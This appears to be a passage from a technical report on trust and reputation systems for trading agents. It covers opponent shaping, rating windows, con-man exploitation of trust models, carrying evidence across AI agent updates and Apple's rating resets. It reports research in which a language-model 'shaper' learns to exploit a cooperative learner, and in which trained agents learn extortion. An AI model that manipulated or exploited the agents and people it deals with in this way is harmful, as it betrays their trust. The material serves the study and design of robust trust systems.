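$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + \Delta\theta_2 \cdot \frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_2}$$

The last term is what agent 1 gains or loses from agent 2's learning step. Agent 1 can influence that step because it depends partly on agent 1's own policy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent's partner learns to defect if the agent always defects, but learns to cooperate if the agent plays tit for tat, and the agent benefits from that cooperation. LOLA agents can therefore learn tit for tat without being programmed to play it.

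In the version that Foerster and colleagues used, each agent receives −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played in line with tit for tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for pairs of naive learners. The next table gives average rewards per round from a separate comparison. "Second-order" LOLA assumes that its opponent is a LOLA agent rather than a naive learner.

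| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA and LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |

An agent does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whatever kind of learner its partner is. Another level of anticipation left both players slightly worse off, so there was no reason to add more, at least in this game.

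These agents could read each other's exact policies, which real trading partners can't do. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to infer the other's policy from its recent actions, in a game where picking up the other player's coins hurts that player. Agents that knew each other's policies picked up their own coins about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents that had to infer them. Naive learners picked up coins indiscriminately. Even a learner that models how others change therefore needs a good, up-to-date record of their behavior.

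LOLA's model of how the other agent changes is also wrong whenever two LOLA agents meet, since each treats the other as naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return, and it proposes a more consistent version. *LOQA* (2024) describes stable opponent shaping as a blend of LOLA and a method with stronger convergence guarantees. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), a later method, Advantage Alignment, can handle more than two agents.

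Other methods look more than one step ahead. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tried this with two copies of a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it. One copy, the learner, updated itself after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated itself only after a series of five games, so its training rewarded it for changes it caused in the learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and scored 1.00 a round each. When a shaper played a learner, the shaper scored 3.96 a round and the learner 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, then less often while the learner kept cooperating. Shapers did about as well whether the learners started out more cooperative or less cooperative.

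Shaping can also help both sides. In a stag hunt, where the best outcome requires both players to take a risk together, each player's reward rose from 1.30 to 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a fuller summary of past moves, but this alone was not enough for it to shape an opponent. The tests covered one small model and simple two-action games, so it is unclear how vulnerable larger models would be.

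### Working out what kind of partner this is

Agents can also learn to anticipate other learners without being given a model of how those learners change. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy set the chance of cooperating on the first move and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had and had to work it out from its moves.

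Weis and colleagues found that learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both training methods they tried. However, the agents ended up defecting if they trained only against other learners or received a description of their partner at the start of each game. In the researchers' account, adapting to a partner during a game makes cooperation possible, and agents in these two conditions had no need to learn to do so.

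Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in steps. Agents that trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify a new partner and find the best response within a single game. That adaptability made them exploitable. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it, the newcomer learned extortion, making cooperation the other player's best option while keeping the larger share of the gains. With one of the training methods, the newcomer scored about 1.25 a round, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. When two extortionists then trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation.

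In this last step, some pairs trained with one of the methods began to cooperate but later fell back into mutual defection. Whether this happened depended on the random seed.

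## How forgetting changes the incentive to behave well

An agent that learns how its partners respond will also learn how long they remember. How quickly buyers forget therefore affects how suppliers behave, as well as how accurately buyers can predict them. The memory length that gives buyers the most accurate predictions may not be the one that best deters cheating.

If a supplier's skill never changes, a buyer can best predict its deliveries by weighting the whole record equally. But in the undiscounted Beta model, a bad delivery after 200 good ones leaves the estimate only half a percentage point lower than another good delivery would have. After 2,000 good ones, the difference is a twentieth of a point. If the supplier can save money by shipping bad parts, the harm to its reputation deters it less and less as its record grows. A buyer who discounts old evidence will predict a steady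 supplier slightly less well, but a bad delivery will always lower the estimate noticeably.

### Window length and the cost of a bad rating

*Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces* (Aperjis and Johari, 2010) studies marketplaces that show a seller's average rating over a fixed number of past sales, T. If each rating is 0 or 1, a bad rating lowers the average by up to 1/T for the next T sales. Lengthening the window from 10 sales to 100 therefore makes the penalty a tenth as large but makes it last ten times as long.

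Suppose buyers pay a premium in proportion to the seller's average rating, up to $20 for a perfect average. If the average covers the last 10 ratings (T = 10), a bad rating costs the seller $2 on each of the next 10 sales. If it covers the last 100 (T = 100), a bad rating costs 20 cents on each of the next 100 sales. The total is $20 either way, but sellers usually prefer money now to money later, so the shorter window deters bad behavior more.

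A longer window can be a stronger deterrent only if the first small drop from a perfect score reduces the premium disproportionately, perhaps because some buyers avoid anyone without a spotless record. Suppose the premium is $20 times the cube of the average rating. A perfect score then earns $20, a 99% score earns $19.41 and a 90% score earns $14.58. The table shows how much one bad rating costs a seller who had a perfect score and behaves well afterward.

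| What $1 from the next sale is worth to the seller now | Cost with T = 10 | Cost with T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.90 | $31.77 | $5.35 |
| $0.99 | $51.31 | $37.28 |
| $0.999 | $53.90 | $56.50 |

If a bad delivery saved the seller $40, the ten-sale window would deter the seller in the middle row, but the 100-sale window would not. The longer window is the stronger deterrent only for the most patient seller. Patience here is measured per sale, so a seller with 50 sales a day is likely to count as patient.

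Aperjis and Johari likewise found that longer windows tend to make patient sellers more truthful. But longer windows also tended to make higher-quality sellers less truthful, an effect this example leaves out. The best window for deterrence is therefore longer for more patient sellers and shorter for higher-quality ones, whereas the best window for prediction depends on how fast a seller's behavior changes and how noisy its outcomes are.

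How steeply the premium rises with reputation also matters in Hazard and Singh's *Macau*, a method for testing reputation systems against agents that choose their most profitable strategy. In most of the tests, the agents were fairly impatient, valuing a dollar in the next round at 80 cents or less. When payment rose in proportion to an agent's Beta estimate, or less steeply, agents did no favors for their partners and used up the reputation they had. When payment rose more steeply, the Beta model worked much better, and more patient agents ended up with better reputations.

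### Why reputations wear out

A long record weakens incentives even if buyers reason perfectly and allow for the possibility that the supplier is behaving well only because it is profitable. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved this in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* for a long-lived player who deals with a sequence of partners, each of whom plays once. Here, the long-lived player is the supplier and the partners are buyers. Buyers think the supplier is either committed, meaning it is always careful, or normal, meaning it does whatever is most profitable in the long run. They see how earlier deliveries turned out but can't see how careful the supplier was. The table gives the payoffs from an example in the paper, with the supplier's first.

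| | Buyer places a large order | Buyer places a small order |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier is careful** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Supplier is careless** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A supplier always earns 1 more by being careless than by being careful. In a single sale, a normal supplier is therefore careless, the buyer places a small order, and each earns 1. A supplier known to be committed to being careful would get large orders and earn 2.

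Now suppose that careful deliveries turn out well 90% of the time and careless ones 30%. If buyers know that the supplier is normal, the most it can average over repeated sales is about 1.83, according to a formula from Cripps and colleagues. It can't reach 2 because buyers have to respond to bad deliveries, and some of those happen even when the supplier is careful. But if buyers think there is even a small chance that the supplier is committed, a sufficiently patient normal supplier can average close to 2, or more, according to an earlier result by Fudenberg and Levine.

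Cripps and colleagues show that this advantage is temporary. In any equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone), buyers eventually learn that a normal supplier is normal. Suppose buyers expected even a normal supplier to be careful with the next delivery. They would then treat a bad result as an accident, and it would not change their beliefs about the supplier's type. If their orders depend only on those beliefs, the supplier would lose nothing by being careless, so it can't be careful every time. Its occasional carelessness will eventually show in its results and reveal its type.

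Buyers may learn very little from each delivery. Suppose they are 99% sure that the supplier is committed, and they know that a normal supplier would be careless with a tenth of its deliveries. If a committed supplier's deliveries turn out badly 10% of the time and a normal one's 16% of the time, a single bad result lowers the buyers' confidence only to 98.4%. But if the supplier is normal and keeps being careless at that rate, buyers would typically be 99% sure that it is normal after about 530 deliveries.

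The result depends on buyers being unable to see the supplier's effort directly. If they could, one careless delivery would reveal the supplier's type, and the fear of that could keep it careful forever. Careful and careless work must each be able to produce any outcome, but buyers must be able to work out from a long run of outcomes which one the supplier has been choosing. The reputation must also be for something a normal supplier wouldn't do in a one-off sale, because a reputation for conduct that is profitable anyway can last.

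A patient supplier may still collect most of the benefit before buyers learn its type, so the result matters mainly to buyers who come late and to anyone who studies a market without knowing how long it has been running. Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing buyers' uncertainty about the supplier's type.

### Hidden replacement

One source of new uncertainty is the chance that someone has replaced the supplier without telling buyers. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, studied a long-lived player who is occasionally replaced at random without the other players knowing. They derived lower bounds on the player's equilibrium payoff at the start and after any history that can occur. If the set of possible types is rich enough, both bounds approach the Stackelberg payoff as the player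 becomes more patient and replacement becomes rarer. The Stackelberg payoff is the most the player could earn by publicly committing to a strategy in advance. The conditions on patience and replacement hold if the players interact very frequently.

Buyers can never become certain about a supplier that may have been replaced. Suppose a supplier has a 1% chance of being replaced before each delivery, and half of all new suppliers are committed. However bad the record, the next buyer must allow at least a 0.5% chance that the supplier is now committed. If buyers expect any other supplier to be careless, each good delivery triples the odds of commitment, because a careful supplier is three times as likely to make one (90% against 30%). Five in a row raise the probability above one half, which is enough to make a large order worthwhile in the example above. A normal supplier with a ruined reputation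 therefore has a reason to start being careful, and one with an excellent reputation can still lose it.

Replacing a supplier without buyers' knowledge makes old evidence a worse guide to the current supplier, but it can preserve the incentive to behave well. Replacement has to be rare, because if suppliers changed every few deliveries, good conduct now would do little to convince later buyers. The model also assumes that replacement is random, whereas a company that chooses when to replace its sales agent might do so just after profiting from the old agent's reputation.

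### When buyers see only recent conduct

Buyers also stay uncertain if they can't see far enough into a supplier's past. In *Limited Records and Reputation* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2009), each short-lived partner sees only the last K periods of the long-lived player's conduct. A supplier with K good deliveries in a row might be committed, or might have cheated just before the visible record begins. Liu and Skrzypacz find a minimum payoff for the long-lived player at any point in the game, as Ekmekci and colleagues do for hidden replacement.

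Limited records can produce a "reputation bubble". A buyer who sees that a supplier recently cheated knows that it isn't committed to honesty. But the buyer also knows that the supplier wants to clear its record before cheating again, because a clean record will make the next victim more trusting. Buying now is therefore fairly safe. Trust grows with each good delivery until the old offense drops off the record, and then the supplier cheats a buyer who doesn't know about it.

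How much buyers benefit from a longer memory depends on whether they will act on what they see. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2024) studies buyers who see only how many times the seller took each action in the last K periods, not when. The seller either customizes each product or saves money by shipping a standard one, and the buyer either keeps the whole order or returns part of it.

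Suppose a buyer is better off keeping an order when the chance of getting a customized product is above 80%, and the seller ships a standard product every tenth time. If buyers see the last ten sales, each buyer finds one standard shipment, which proves that the seller isn't committed to customizing. But the buyer doesn't know when that shipment occurred, so to the buyer, the chance that the next shipment will be standard is only about 10%, and it still makes sense to keep the order. The seller can go on cheating every tenth buyer without losing any sales.

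If buyers remember the last four sales, a seller who cheats once every four sales would expose them to a 25% risk of being cheated. They would return part of their orders, and the periodic cheating would no longer be profitable. Pei proves that buyers get close to their best possible payoff in every equilibrium only if the memory length, K, is below a cutoff. With a longer memory, more buyers can punish each lapse, but each has less reason to do so.

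A patient seller can benefit from good conduct even when buyers have short memories. Pei shows that as long as buyers see at least the seller's last action, the seller can earn about as much as one committed to always customizing. The result assumes that customizing costs the seller less when buyers keep their orders. It also assumes that buyers can't tell how long the seller has been in business, which would be unusual in a marketplace that displays the date each seller joined.

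In this example, buyers who saw ten sales correctly expected the seller to ship standard products 10% of the time, but they had no reason to punish the seller on behalf of later buyers.

### How long to keep good and bad records

A reputation system can also keep good and bad records for different lengths of time. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021), in *Memory and Markets*, consider a market where sellers' quality changes at random and buyers leave accurate feedback. They find that if average quality is low, keeping all records forever eventually ends trade.

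Suppose a good product is worth $2 to a buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and each costs the seller $1. At any time 40% of sellers are good, and each seller's quality is redrawn about once a year. Buyers will pay enough to cover the seller's cost only if the seller is at least 50% likely to be good. After a bad sale, that probability falls to zero and then climbs back toward 40%. It never reaches 50%, so nobody buys from that seller again. Every good seller eventually turns bad, makes a bad sale and drops out too.

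Suppose the marketplace records only bad sales and deletes them after 500 days. Sellers without a visible record include newcomers, good sellers and sellers whose bad records have expired. If each seller has a product to offer about five times a year, this group settles at about 76% good sellers, because a bad seller who makes a sale leaves the group for 500 days. An average product from the group is worth $1.52, and trade continues. With these numbers, bad records must last at least 39 days to keep the group's average value above $1.

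Good records have the opposite effect. If buyers can see who recently made a good sale, they prefer those sellers, and the sellers without records are worse on average. Buyers may then stop trying them, and nobody finds out which ones have become good. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo therefore recommend that, when average quality is low, markets keep bad records for a long time and good records for a short time.

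Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo contrast their recommendation with that of Elul and Gottardi, who argue for forgetting loan defaults while keeping successful repayments forever. The two recommendations address different problems. Elul and Gottardi are concerned with borrowers' effort, while sellers in Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's main model can't affect their quality and care only about the current sale. In extensions with patient sellers and costly effort, the same policies work under a narrower range of conditions.

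### Earning trust and spending it

Many trust models give an agent credit for good conduct without checking whether the conduct follows a pattern. *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems* (Salehi-Abari and White, 2009) describes a flour mill that sends a bakery ten good shipments of 50 kilograms each. The bakery doubles its order, and the mill ships 100 kilograms of bad flour. The bakery goes back to ordering 50 kilograms, the mill goes back to shipping good flour, and the cycle repeats. Because the mill cheats when the order is largest, a sixth of the flour is bad even though only one shipment in 11 is.

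*Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (Salehi-Abari and White, 2010) examines which trust models a con-man agent can exploit forever. The agent cheats whenever its trust score reaches a chosen target, then behaves well until the score recovers. The table shows how many good dealings the agent needs after each bad one to return to a score of 0.8. The Beta model's scores run from 0 to 1, while the others run from −1 to 1.

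| Trust model | Good dealings needed per bad one | Must the cheat know the model's settings? |
|---|---|---|
| Beta model | 4 | No |
| Regret, a weighted average that favors recent ratings | 9 at most | No |
| FIRE, which discounts ratings exponentially by age | 6 (with one typical setting) | Yes |
| Yu and Singh's model, which raises or lowers trust by set rates | 3 (with one typical setting) | Yes |

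In all four models, the number stays the same or stays below a fixed limit no matter how often the agent cheats. Discounting doesn't help, because an agent that behaves well for a while after each offense benefits when the buyer forgets the offense.

The Beta model correctly estimates how often such an agent behaves well, giving 0.8 for one that does so four times out of five. But the buyer is wrong to treat each dealing as an independent 20% risk, because the agent chooses when to cheat. A buyer who noticed the cycle could order nothing on the day the agent plans to cheat.

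Larger penalties don't necessarily stop the cycle either. Salehi-Abari and White set Yu and Singh's model so that trust fell ten times as fast as it rose. An agent that behaved well 20 times for every offense still ended up trusted.

### Losing trust faster than gaining it

Salehi-Abari and White's solution, which they call AER, makes every offense harder to repair than the last. It extends Yu and Singh's model, in which a good dealing closes a fraction *g* of the gap between the current score and full trust. If the score is high enough, a bad dealing divides that gap by 1 − l, where *l* is the loss rate. The number of good dealings needed to repair one bad one is therefore

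$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - l)}{\ln(1 - g)}$$

With fixed rates, *n* never changes. AER changes both rates after every offense, using the old value of *l* on the right-hand side:

$$g \leftarrow g(1 - l), \qquad l \leftarrow l + \gamma(1 - l)$$

where γ controls how fast the penalty grows. Starting from g = 0.1 and l = 0.2, with γ = 0.1, the first five offenses take about 4, 7, 14, 29 and 65 good dealings to repair. No fixed cycle of cheating can keep up with this, and Salehi-Abari and White prove that AER defeats the attack.

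Honest agents that make mistakes can't keep repairing their reputations either. A supplier with an accident rate of 2% has about 49 good dealings between failures, which is enough, on average, to repair each of its first four failures but not the fifth. An earlier version of the rule lets *g* recover during good behavior, but that doesn't solve the problem. In a test with 20 good dealings for each bad one, *g* had fallen to 0.00005 or less after 400 dealings. An honest supplier that failed by accident just as often would probably have fared about as badly, because the rule depends only on outcomes and so treats accidents and fraud alike.

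A rule this strict can also destroy the incentive it was meant to create. After six failures at the settings above, each good interaction closes only about half a percent of the gap to full trust. An agent with a low score gains almost nothing by behaving well and has little trust left to lose by cheating. It may find returning under a new name easier than rebuilding its score.

Milder rules have a similar drawback. MiniRep's recent record, which moves 30% of the way toward a bad result and 8% toward a good one, would average about 0.84 for an honest supplier that succeeded 95% of the time and about 0.71 for one that succeeded 90% of the time. This widens the difference between them from five points to 13, which should discourage corner-cutting. But one accident would take the better supplier from 0.84 to 0.58, and a buyer who insisted on 0.8 would have to see nine good deliveries before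 trusting it again.

Hazard and Singh also question whether trust should be slow to earn and quick to lose. They compare two hypothetical systems that lead a strategic agent to the same stable reputation. In one, the agent gains reputation quickly and uses it up slowly, and in the other it does the reverse. They prefer the first because a mistaken reputation returns to its proper level sooner. However, they compare only two particular curves, and the comparison concerns the accuracy of the reputation more than the harm an agent does while its reputation is adjusting.

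TrustGuard, which Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu proposed in 2005 for peer-to-peer networks, tries to punish repeated cheating without treating every lapse as severely. It combines an agent's current score *R*, its long-run average $\bar{R}$ and the latest change in its score:

$$\text{trust} = \alpha R + \beta \bar{R} + \gamma\,\Delta R$$

The average makes it harder to erase a bad history with a short spell of good behavior, and the last term makes trust fall as soon as an agent starts to misbehave. The system can give falls more weight than rises, so an agent doesn't earn a large bonus for recovering from its misconduct.

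Suppose a trust score gives a weight of 0.5 to the agent's current score, 0.5 to its average score and 0.2 to the latest change in its score. One agent scores 1.0 for nine periods and then drops to 0.4. Its average is now 0.94, so its trust falls from 1.0 to 0.55. Another agent has alternated between 1.0 and 0.4, so its average is 0.7. If rises earn no bonus, its trust is 0.85 in a good period and 0.43 in a bad one. The first agent regains most of its lost trust when its score recovers. The second needs a long period of good behavior to get back to 1.0.

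TrustGuard still can't distinguish an accident from a betrayal, and its change term can move a score too far when the score is based on only a few dealings. The bakery that buys from the flour mill could learn more by comparing failures on large and small orders. Accidents should affect both at similar rates unless large orders are harder to fill, but all of the mill's bad shipments were large.

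## Carrying evidence over to an updated or new version

Sometimes a buyer knows when an agent changes. For example, the supplier may announce that its sales agent will run on a new model from Monday, or the version number in the agent's registry entry may go up. The buyer still has to decide how much the old version's record should count toward the estimate for the new one.

### A carry-over weight for old evidence

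Medical statisticians face the same question when a new trial resembles an earlier one. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed a way to use part of the earlier data. Let L(θ) be the probability of the old results if the true success rate is θ, and let π₀(θ) be the prior before any data. The power prior for the new study is

$$\pi(\theta) \propto L(\theta)^{a}\,\pi_0(\theta)$$

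The exponent *a*, a number between 0 and 1, is the carry-over weight. With *s* old successes and *f* old failures, L(θ) is θ^s(1 − θ)^f, so raising it to the power *a* multiplies both counts by *a*. In the Beta model, the estimate for the new version becomes

$$\text{estimated success rate} = \frac{a\,s_{\text{old}} + s_{\text{new}} + 1}{a\,n_{\text{old}} + n_{\text{new}} + 2}$$

where *n* is the number of dealings with each version. A forgetting factor shrinks the old evidence a little with every new dealing, while a carry-over weight shrinks it once, on the day of the update.

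Suppose the old version of a sales agent made 190 good deliveries out of 200. The table shows the estimate for the new version on its first day and after six deliveries, depending on how they went.

| Carry-over weight | Old dealings count as | At release | After 3 good in 6 | After 6 good in 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
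| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

If the buyer gives the old version's record full weight, three failures in the new version's first six deliveries hardly change the estimate of its reliability. If the buyer ignores that record, the new version is still rated below its predecessor after six flawless deliveries. A weight of 0.05 gives the new version a fairly high starting estimate but with much more uncertainty (a standard deviation of 9 percentage points instead of 1.6), so the first few deliveries change the estimate noticeably.

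### Letting the first results decide

The buyer can also use the new results to judge whether the old ones still apply. Suppose an update has a 10% chance of changing the agent's behavior. If the behavior is unchanged, the buyer counts all 200 old dealings. If it has changed, the buyer counts none of them and treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

The new version then makes three good deliveries out of six. An unchanged agent would do this 0.33% of the time. For a changed agent, every number of successes from zero to six is equally likely, so the chance of exactly three is one in seven, or 14.3%. The result is 43 times as probable for a changed agent as for an unchanged one. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 43 gives odds of 4.8 to 1, or a probability of about 83% that the agent has changed.

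The buyer can average the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent is unchanged, the estimate is 0.93, and if it has changed, it is 0.50. The average is 0.57, the same as a carry-over weight of about 0.008 would give. Other results would have led to quite different conclusions:

| Good deliveries in the first six | Probability that behavior changed | Combined estimate |
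|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.93 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.57 |

The old record keeps nearly all its influence while the new version behaves like the old one, and loses most of it after a few surprises. But this result depends on the assumption that 10% of updates change behavior. If only 1% did, three good deliveries out of six would raise the probability that this update changed behavior to only 30%. The uniform prior for a changed agent is also rather extreme, because it makes a fall to a 20% success rate as likely as a fall to 90%, and most suppliers wouldn't release a version that succeeded only 20% of the time.

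Six deliveries are also too few to determine the carry-over weight precisely. The result is 43 times as probable with a weight of 0 as with a weight of 1, but only about three times as probable with a weight of 0 as with a weight of 0.05. A buyer who has seen only one update has to get the weight, or the chance of a change, largely from other sources.

### Learning from other versions, copies and makers

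Earlier updates are the obvious place to look. A hierarchical model assumes that each version has its own success rate and that these rates come from a common distribution, which the buyer estimates from all the versions so far. If that distribution is a Beta distribution with average μ, the estimate for a new version with *s* successes in *n* dealings is

$$\frac{\kappa\mu + s}{\kappa + n}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\text{variance between versions}} - 1$$

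κ is the number of dealings the family history is worth. The more the versions resemble each other, the larger it is. Suppose two suppliers have each released five versions, with records long enough to treat each version's success rate as exact. Each supplier then releases a sixth version, which makes three good deliveries out of six.

| | Earlier versions' success rates | Average | κ | Estimate for the new version |
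|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady supplier** | 0.95, 0.97, 0.85, 0.93, 0.90 | 0.92 | 32 | 0.85 |
| **Erratic supplier** | 0.99, 0.95, 0.60, 0.90, 0.76 | 0.84 | 4 | 0.64 |

If the buyer had 200 dealings with each version, the steady supplier's 1,000 old dealings would count as about 32 and the erratic supplier's as about four. More dealings with the old versions wouldn't raise these numbers, because they would reveal nothing more about how much versions differ. Five versions are a small sample for estimating a variance, so κ is uncertain. The model also ignores the order of the versions, although a new version probably has more in common with the last one than with the first.

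The same method works with more levels, with copies grouped by version, versions grouped by maker, and all makers grouped into the market. A buyer that has seen only one update from a new maker can use the typical variation between other makers' versions to estimate how much the new maker's versions will vary. Copies that run the same model with the same instructions should differ very little, so a failure by one should count almost fully against the rest. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that agents trained on the same data and given the same prompts tend to make the same mistakes. A buyer would therefore learn little more from testing a hundred copies on one easy task than from testing one.

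Pooling also means that a new version starts with a reputation based on its predecessors' behavior. Suppose a maker's versions have an average success rate of 0.80, and a buyer requires an estimated rate of at least 0.9. If the maker's versions have performed similarly (κ = 32), a new one needs 32 successful deliveries in a row to qualify. If their performance has varied widely (κ = 4), it needs four. An agent with no known maker, starting from the ordinary Beta(1, 1) prior, needs eight.

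In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1996) examined how a group's reputation affects newcomers' incentives. Outsiders see each member's track record only imperfectly, so they also judge members by how the group has behaved. A newcomer to a distrusted group gains less from behaving well because others will remain suspicious. It may therefore choose to be dishonest, which confirms the group's bad reputation. Tirole shows that new members can suffer for their predecessors' misconduct long after those predecessors have left, and works out the conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

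The members of Tirole's groups each look after their own interests, whereas the maker of an agent gains or loses from the reputation of all its versions. Pooling the versions' reputations gives the maker a reason to test a new version carefully, because a bad one will make buyers warier of the next. It also lets a maker with a good reputation sell a poor version, at least for a while, because buyers trust the earlier ones.

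### Expiring old evidence at each update

Mittal proposes the strictest rule, a carry-over weight of zero, for open networks in which AI agents hire other agents they can't inspect. The aim is to prevent what economists call a "market for lemons", where buyers can't tell good products from bad and pay only for average quality, so good sellers give up. Mittal would add a layer of trust information on top of the protocols that agents use to find and call each other. When a provider changes the model behind an advertised service, this layer would expire earlier evidence and require new tests.

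Under this system, an agent that lists a skill would also publish its estimated success rate, the test behind the estimate, the version tested and an expiry date. In Mittal's example, an agent claims a reliability of about 0.91 at summarizing contract clauses, based on version 3.2 and valid for thirty days. Callers could check an agent with a task whose answer they already knew. Because good test tasks take a lot of work to design, an independent party could also run a public benchmark once and publish a signed record that anyone could reproduce.

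Expiry protects buyers from a supplier that builds a record with a good model and then switches to a cheap one. But it treats a small repair like a complete replacement. Suppose the agent with 190 good deliveries out of 200 misreads one order in a hundred, and fixing this requires a new version. The fix would raise its true success rate from 0.95 to 0.96, but its estimated rate would fall from 0.95 to 0.50 until someone tested the new version. The supplier might reasonably leave the fault unfixed. Mittal's paper is conceptual and has no data on how suppliers would respond.

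### Apple's rating resets

From 2008 until September 2017, the most prominent rating on Apple's App Store covered only an app's current version. Each update replaced it with the words "No Ratings" until five customers had rated the new version. Philip Schiller, the Apple executive in charge of the store, described developers with a 4.7 average who preferred not to submit bug fixes. From September 19, 2017, developers could choose with each update whether to reset their rating or keep it.

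Leyden (2021), in *Platform Design and Innovation Incentives*, used this change to measure how resets affected updating. The weekly data cover the year before the change and the year after. To exclude abandoned apps and hobby projects, Leyden kept only apps that had ranked in the top 200 of a category list for at least four weeks and for at least a quarter of their time on the store, and that averaged at least one new rating a month. This left about 1.48 million weekly observations. Leyden then tested whether the relationship between an app's current rating and its chance of being updated in a given week changed in September 2017. The analysis compares each app with itself over time and accounts for anything that affected a whole category in a particular week.

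In the version of the study published in 2025, Leyden estimates that updating rose by roughly 35%. The effect appeared immediately and lasted. Apple had announced the change a few months ahead, so developers might have held back updates in the meantime, but excluding that summer barely changed the main estimate in Leyden's 2023 working paper.

The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. Every app came under the new policy on the same day, so the data mainly show how highly rated apps changed relative to poorly rated ones. In the working paper, each extra star was associated with a chance of a weekly update that was 1.65 percentage points lower before the change and 0.58 points lower afterward. Multiplying the difference of 1.07 points by the average rating of about four stars gives 4.3 points, or 33% of the earlier rate. This calculation assumes that the policy would not affect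 a hypothetical app with zero stars. If customers saw an unrated app as equivalent to a three-star one, the estimated rise for the average app would be only about 1.1 points, or 8%. The raw weekly rate rose from 12.7% to 13.5%.

Highly rated apps were the most affected because they had the most to lose. The change per star was also almost three times as large for apps outside the top quarter by downloads (1.15 points) as for apps in it (0.41 points). A niche word processor may depend on its rating to attract customers, while a dominant one can probably attract them without it. The published article adds that apps facing a long wait for new ratings responded more strongly, but the difference in the working paper was tiny (0.82 points against 0.77).

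Customers also lost information under the old policy. Apps displayed "No Ratings" in 30.3% of weekly observations before the change and 6.7% after. Leyden also found that average ratings and the number of new ratings rose once resets became optional. Ratings are an indirect measure of quality, but these results suggest that developers had been doing less work under the old policy, rather than saving up the same improvements for fewer releases.

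If an AI agent's record expires when it is updated, suppliers with good records probably lose the most, and they may put off improvements as a result. Among them, those with few customers would be hurt most, because they would take longest to rebuild their records. Giving the old evidence partial weight reduces the penalty. With a weight of 0.05, the agent whose supplier corrects the misread orders starts at 0.88 instead of 0.50. Letting the supplier choose whether to keep or reset the record, as Apple now does, removes the penalty for good agents but also lets bad ones discard their records.

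Other features of the App Store apply less well to AI agents. An app's rating can recover only when customers rate it, whereas a tester can run an AI agent through hundreds of tasks before anyone relies on it. If such tests are cheap and resemble the real work, a reset harms the supplier much less. Leyden also assumes that an update improves an app on average, so fewer updates hurt customers. Buyers of an agent's services may face a greater risk from a bad update, particularly if the agent spends their money.

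The largest difference between apps and agents is that app updates pass through Apple's store, so a developer can't hide one, while an agent's supplier can often change the model without telling anyone. If suppliers lose a good record by disclosing an update, a strict expiry rule may lead them to hide updates rather than make fewer. Some suppliers may not even know about a change, because another company runs the model for them.

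### How much updates change AI agents

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed an AI agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. They used a nine-part checklist, including conversation structure, delays and audio quality. They also gave an overall impression and flagged critical failures, such as lost data or a dropped session.

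The firm released three updates that affected the agent's behavior. The first, on April 12, added a new voice model, rewrote the text-to-speech code and changed much of the agent's instructions. Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches after each update with the two before it, adjusting for differences between reviewers. Changes are in standard deviations of the scores, except for critical failures.

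| Update | Checklist average | Conversation structure | Critical failures | Overall impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 12 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +4.7 points | −0.43 |
| July 16 | 0.00 | +0.11 | −0.8 points | −0.09 |
| July 29 | +0.12 | +0.32 | −0.7 points | −0.05 |

After the April update, the agent conducted better-organized interviews but had more critical failures. A buyer who looked only at the checklist average would have trusted it more. The July 16 update also introduced a new voice model, but the scores hardly changed, so a new model doesn't always change the agent's behavior.

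Each comparison rests on only four batches, and Zhang and Esposito treat the figures as rough magnitudes. A fault in the recording system may have caused some of the apparent critical failures, and the mix of candidates was also changing. One reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than another, a larger difference than the agent's whole improvement over the period (0.53). When the stricter reviewer joined in May, the unadjusted scores stopped rising. Anyone comparing an old version with a new one therefore needs the same reviewers to grade both.

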